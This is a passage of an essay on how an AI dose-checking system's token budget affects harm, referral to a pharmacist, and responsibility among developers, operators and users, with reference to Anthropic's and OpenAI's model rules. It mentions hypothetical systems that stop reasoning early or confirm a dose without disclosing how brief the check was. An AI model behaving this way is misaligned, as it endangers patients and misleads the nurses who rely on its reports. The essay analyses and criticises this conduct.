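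The table compares whole policies, with costs averaged over all files and tokens at the standard price of 0.02 units per thousand.

| Policy when the search finds nothing | Tokens | Pharmacist | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, then confirm | 0.01 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 500 tokens, then refer | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 5,000 tokens, then confirm | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20,000 tokens, then confirm | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
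| 20,000 tokens, then refer | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.38 |
| No system, pharmacist checks every file | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A small system that behaves as it should is slightly worse than no system. Over 10,000 files, it saves the pharmacist 20 consultations, worth 20 units, but uses 100 units' worth of tokens.

### What else the system could do

Referral sends the pharmacist 9,980 of every 10,000 files, and only one in 55 of them contains a danger. People who see that many harmless files stop looking closely. In a since-replaced version of its Model Spec (the published rules for its models' behavior), OpenAI (2025) similarly warned that users who have to approve many trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything. If the pharmacist's attention slips and she catches only half the dangers, a referral prevents 0.90 units of harm but causes 1. Referral also takes time. Delay is ten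 times as harmful for the urgent patient, so a referral might cause 10 units of harm, and then the small system should confirm the dose despite the risk.

Asking for more compute can be better than either. If the system has found nothing after 500 tokens, another 19,500 would cost 0.39 units and leave about 0.20 units of expected harm, for a total of 0.59, compared with 1 for the pharmacist. The request makes sense only if somebody can grant it quickly and the system's record shows that more tokens help, which they hardly do beyond 20,000. The system must also get approval before using the extra compute. In the same document, OpenAI forbade its models to accumulate compute as a goal of their own, but told them to notify the user and seek approval when a wider mandate would substantially improve the result. If the system asks for more compute on every file, the operator has chosen the wrong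 cap.

The system could also confirm the dose with a warning, which takes almost no extra compute. A specific warning can be useful. If the nurse reads "I found no danger, but I did not calculate kidney clearance," she knows what to ask next, and the small system can find the patient's blood value when she asks for it directly. A general warning is much less useful. If the same sentence accompanies 9,980 of 10,000 answers, it doesn't help her decide which files to doubt, and if she gives the drug anyway, the expected harm is still 1.80.

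A system that follows a conservative rule doesn't have to weigh anything. The crudest such rule is to recommend the lower dose whenever the search was short. But most patients have no hidden danger, and this rule would undertreat them. It is better than referral only if undertreating a patient does less than about 1.02 units of harm, and better than confirming only if the harm is less than about 1.84 units.

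A better rule would refer patients based on a partial result. Suppose again that the part of the clearance formula that combines age and weight gives a low figure for one patient in ten, including everyone in hidden danger, and that the system can calculate this figure within 500 tokens. If it refers only those patients, the pharmacist sees 1,000 files instead of 9,980 and still catches all 200 dangers. This averages 0.11 units per file, compared with 0.60 for the large system working alone. But someone has to discover the pattern first, and the rule does nothing about dangers that don't fit the pattern.

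Declining to answer is appropriate when the nurse has another way to check the dose. If she has none, a refusal leaves her to choose between giving an unchecked drug and withholding it. In this example, withholding it is worse for the patient than a 2 percent risk of harm.

### Whether a system can tell that it has thought too little

Each of these options except a fixed rule requires the system to recognize that its search was inadequate. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models adjust their reasoning to difficulty only loosely. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study, when one model checked itself on a post, the others usually did too, as we would expect if hard posts prompt more thought. In Kraishan's tests on management decisions, a larger reasoning allowance had much less effect on some models, though perhaps those decisions needed no more thought.

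It is harder to believe that every model in Madur's study used the right amount of reasoning, since some wrote far more than others about the same moral scenarios. Some of the gap may reflect how much computation each model does without writing it out. Long reasoning isn't reliably careful either, as Gema and colleagues found with logic puzzles. A run much longer than usual may have gone wrong, which is a reason to refer the file instead of trusting the answer.

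None of these experiments raised the stakes while holding difficulty fixed, so they can't show whether models think harder when a mistake would do more harm. A tester could use identical files and vary only how dangerous the drug is. She should record whether the system calls the pharmacist as well as how many tokens it uses. At the standard price, a missed danger has to be 80 times worse before a dosing system should go from 20,000 tokens to 100,000, but only about five times worse before it should call the pharmacist. A system that responds well to stakes may therefore reason for as long as before and then hand the file to the pharmacist.

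Matching effort to difficulty also goes wrong when a problem looks easier than it is. Suppose a system checks 10,000 files that contain 200 hidden dangers. It spends 20,000 tokens on each of the 2,500 files that look complicated and 500 on each of the rest, but the dangers are equally common in both groups. The system finds 45 of the 50 dangers in the complicated-looking files and only 15 of the 150 in the others. It therefore finds 60 in total, using an average of 5,375 tokens per file. Spending 5,000 tokens on every file would have found 120.

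In a case like this, the system needs a figure for how often searches of a given length miss something, because looking more closely at its own reasoning would reveal little. Only its designers can measure that figure, and they can put it in the system's instructions. They can also give the system a list of the values that every dose depends on, such as the patient's weight, so that it can check whether any are missing. A list covers only dangers that somebody anticipated, but checking it takes few tokens.

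The operator can have the software send every run that reaches its cap to the pharmacist, which avoids relying on the system's self-knowledge. This is especially useful under budget forcing, where an answer cut short may look just like a finished one. It won't catch a run that stops before the cap because the system wrongly treats its work as finished.

### Who answers for the budget

Anthropic uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions its model Claude takes into account: Anthropic itself, operators and users. Each of them may have helped to set the budget, and so may the model, which decides how much of the budget to use. Each party's share of the responsibility depends on whether it could have changed the budget, what it would have had to give up to do so, and what it knew about the budget's effects.

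A model has to stop when it reaches a hard cap, but a cap does not explain why a model stops after 400 tokens with thousands left. If the model is an agent, it has used its resources badly. If it is only a product, the developer trained it to stop too soon. A model can also reason for too long, since generating tokens can use up the user's time and money, as OpenAI pointed out in 2025.

A system that has wasted its token budget still does right to call the pharmacist, though calling doesn't excuse the waste. The same reasoning applies to a case Smith imagines, in which a gunman gives a professor, Linda, one minute to inspect two guns and find out which is unloaded. She must then fire one of them at a student, or he will kill everyone in the room. Linda is flustered and doesn't inspect them. She picks the type that she knows misfires slightly more often, and it kills the student. Smith holds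 that Linda did wrong to waste the minute, but that her choice of gun was still right given what she believed by then. Similarly, if Judy foolishly takes out a mortgage she can't afford, she still ought to make the payments.

Smith uses such cases against any view on which an agent's obligations depend on what she would have believed if she had investigated properly. Linda didn't investigate, so she can't know what she would have found, and she can't use the view to decide what to do. The feasible standard faces the same problem, since a system that has used its budget badly can't tell what it would have concluded if it had used it better. I think the answer is to apply the standard at the right time. While the system has tokens left, it ought to use them in a way that would reveal the danger. When they are gone, it ought to choose the best remaining option, based on what it has found and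 how unreliable its search was. Fewer options may remain by then. In another of Smith's cases, a space-station medic who didn't look up antibiotics before launch has left the best one on Earth. Likewise, if a system wastes time, the pharmacist may have gone home.

Users often choose an effort level without knowing how it affects accuracy. A nurse who selects "low" because the ward is busy is not much to blame if the screen describes that setting only as faster. If the screen showed that the setting misses nine in ten hidden dangers, she would share the responsibility for using it on long files.

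The operator usually has more to answer for. It knows what the system is for, can test it on old files and can raise the cap in seconds. Philosophers hold that blame for acting in ignorance can trace back to an earlier choice that caused the ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls that choice a "benighting act", Holly Smith's term. An operator that sets a cap of 500 tokens does something similar, except that it causes the system's ignorance rather than its own.

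Developers know less about any particular hospital, but their defaults take effect wherever nobody makes a choice. They are also best placed to compare effort levels across many customers. A hospital is mainly at fault if it ignores a developer's warning that the default is unsuitable for long medical files, but the developer is mainly at fault if it recommended that setting for checking doses. More than one party can be fully to blame, because a bad default is no less bad when the operator could have fixed it.

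### Whether the feasible standard rewards buying less compute

If a smaller budget reduces what a system ought to find, a hospital can apparently lower the standard by spending less. Suppose no pharmacist is available and the hospital sets the cap at 500 tokens instead of 20,000. It saves 3,900 units on every 10,000 files, but its patients suffer 16,000 more units of harm. Under the feasible standard, the system had no obligation to find most of the dangers it missed.

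The reply is that choosing the budget is also an act, and the hospital had the time and the figures to judge it. The hospital could have worked out that the larger cap prevents about four times as much harm as it costs, so it ought to have paid for the larger cap. The small budget excuses the system but not the hospital. Stopping early doesn't excuse a model either, because the tokens it left unused count among its resources.

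The hospital might never have thought about the cap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers accept that a person is to blame for the results of her ignorance only if she had earlier consciously done something she believed to be wrong. On that view, a purchasing manager who accepted the default without thinking about it might not be to blame. Critics object that people could then avoid blame simply by not thinking about whether their conduct was wrong. This resembles the objection about buying less compute, and it counts against requiring conscious awareness more than against the feasible standard. The manager knew the system would be checking drugs, which was reason enough to ask how well it did so.

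Sometimes a small budget is the right one. A hospital that has to divide a fixed supply of tokens among thousands of patients does nothing wrong by limiting each file to 5,000 tokens. The reply allows for this because it depends on whether the choice of budget was justified, and a low cap isn't always a way to avoid responsibility.

The duty to refer also removes much of the incentive to choose the small system. A hospital with a pharmacist pays 1.01 units per file for the small system if it refers when it should, compared with 0.60 for the large one. However, this works only if the same organization pays for both the tokens and the pharmacist. A software company that sells dose checks at a fixed price keeps what it saves on tokens. The hospital pays for the additional referrals, and patients suffer the harm from missed ones. In that case, the contract should state how often the system may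 miss a danger, and the hospital should test whether the system stays within that limit.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the operator lets another AI system choose the cap and that system's own budget is too small for it to choose well. Tracing back who set each budget should lead to a person or company that had time to consider the matter. If it doesn't, the harm may be nobody's fault, which is uncomfortable but sometimes true of human institutions too.

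### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, discusses a similar problem. Compared with a human professional, Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to or see the wider situation, and it may be unable to pause and consult a colleague. Anthropic concludes that Claude may therefore need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high. Waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask someone its question while it keeps working, or to make its choices easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

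This is close to what the small dosing system needs. Nobody can undo an injection, so the time to call the pharmacist is just before confirming the dose. But a hospital shouldn't assume its dose checker will behave this way. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, says that some specialized models don't fully fit it, and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

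OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Two of the new version's five values are directly relevant to short budgets. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, and honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A dosing system that confirmed a dose after a brief search, without mentioning how brief it was, would have trouble meeting either value.

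*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. OpenAI now tells its models to seek clarification when necessary or offer safer alternatives, which covers two of the small system's options. It also wants a model to consider how a user might respond if given the chance to think more deliberately, but not to treat that prediction as the user's decision. On that approach, a system that suspects a danger should tell the nurse and let her decide.

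OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside the company can override, to a level where users can override it. This could make the system less cautious. For example, a nurse tired of interruptions might tell it to stop asking before it acts. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment from Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

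Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A rule has an advantage when the system has only 500 tokens, because it can follow "refer every file you haven't finished checking" without working out what a conscientious professional would do. A trained disposition may take just as few tokens if the system can act on it without reasoning it out each time, and it may work better in cases no rule covers.

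Published rules help only as far as models follow them. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec, earlier reasoning models such as o3 did clearly better than models without reasoning, and later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests covered text conversations but not agentic work, in which OpenAI expects a model to fill in details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. A dose checker that releases drugs without a nurse's approval would be doing agentic work.

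### When careful reasoning goes to those who can pay

Ord observed in 2025 that users with more money can now buy more capable AI, and that OpenAI charged ten times as much for the versions of its models that used the most inference compute. An earlier version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money can buy a better Coke than the one the bum on the corner is drinking. AI was similar until inference scaling, because about a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality of help.

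The dosing case suggests that this inequality matters most at small budgets, because the first 20,000 tokens provide nearly all the benefit. A patient whose hospital can afford only 500 tokens has the same claim to safe treatment as one whose hospital buys 100,000, even though the two systems have different obligations. If the richer hospital gave up 80,000 of its 100,000 tokens for one file, its patient's expected harm would rise by 0.02 units. Those tokens could raise the budgets of 17 patients elsewhere from 500 to 5,000, which would prevent 17 units of harm.

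This supports a minimum level of reasoning for medical and similar uses, whatever the customer pays, but not the maximum for everyone, because compute is limited. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once. When compute is short, a minimum of 20,000 tokens per file could leave some patients with no check at all, and a lower minimum for everyone would protect more people.

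If a poor clinic can't afford more tokens, the clinic and its system aren't necessarily at fault for the dangers they miss, but a health authority or developer that could easily have paid for the tokens may be. Ord suggests that the first AI systems to match human workers could cost more to run than the workers do, if they need enough inference. In that case, the clinic may get careful thought more cheaply from a pharmacist than from more compute.

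Money probably buys less of an advantage on contested moral questions. According to Ord, more inference helps most on tasks with verifiable answers and can also help on tasks with many steps. The dosing file has both features. A wealthy user asking who should get a donated kidney may receive a longer answer, but the experiments on moral judgment give no general reason to expect a better one.

Regulation based on training compute can't account for these differences. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 500-token and 20,000-token systems run the same trained model, so they fall on the same side of any such threshold, even though the 500-token system misses nine times as many dangers. To protect the poorer hospital's patients, a regulator would have to test the system at the token budget that hospital uses.
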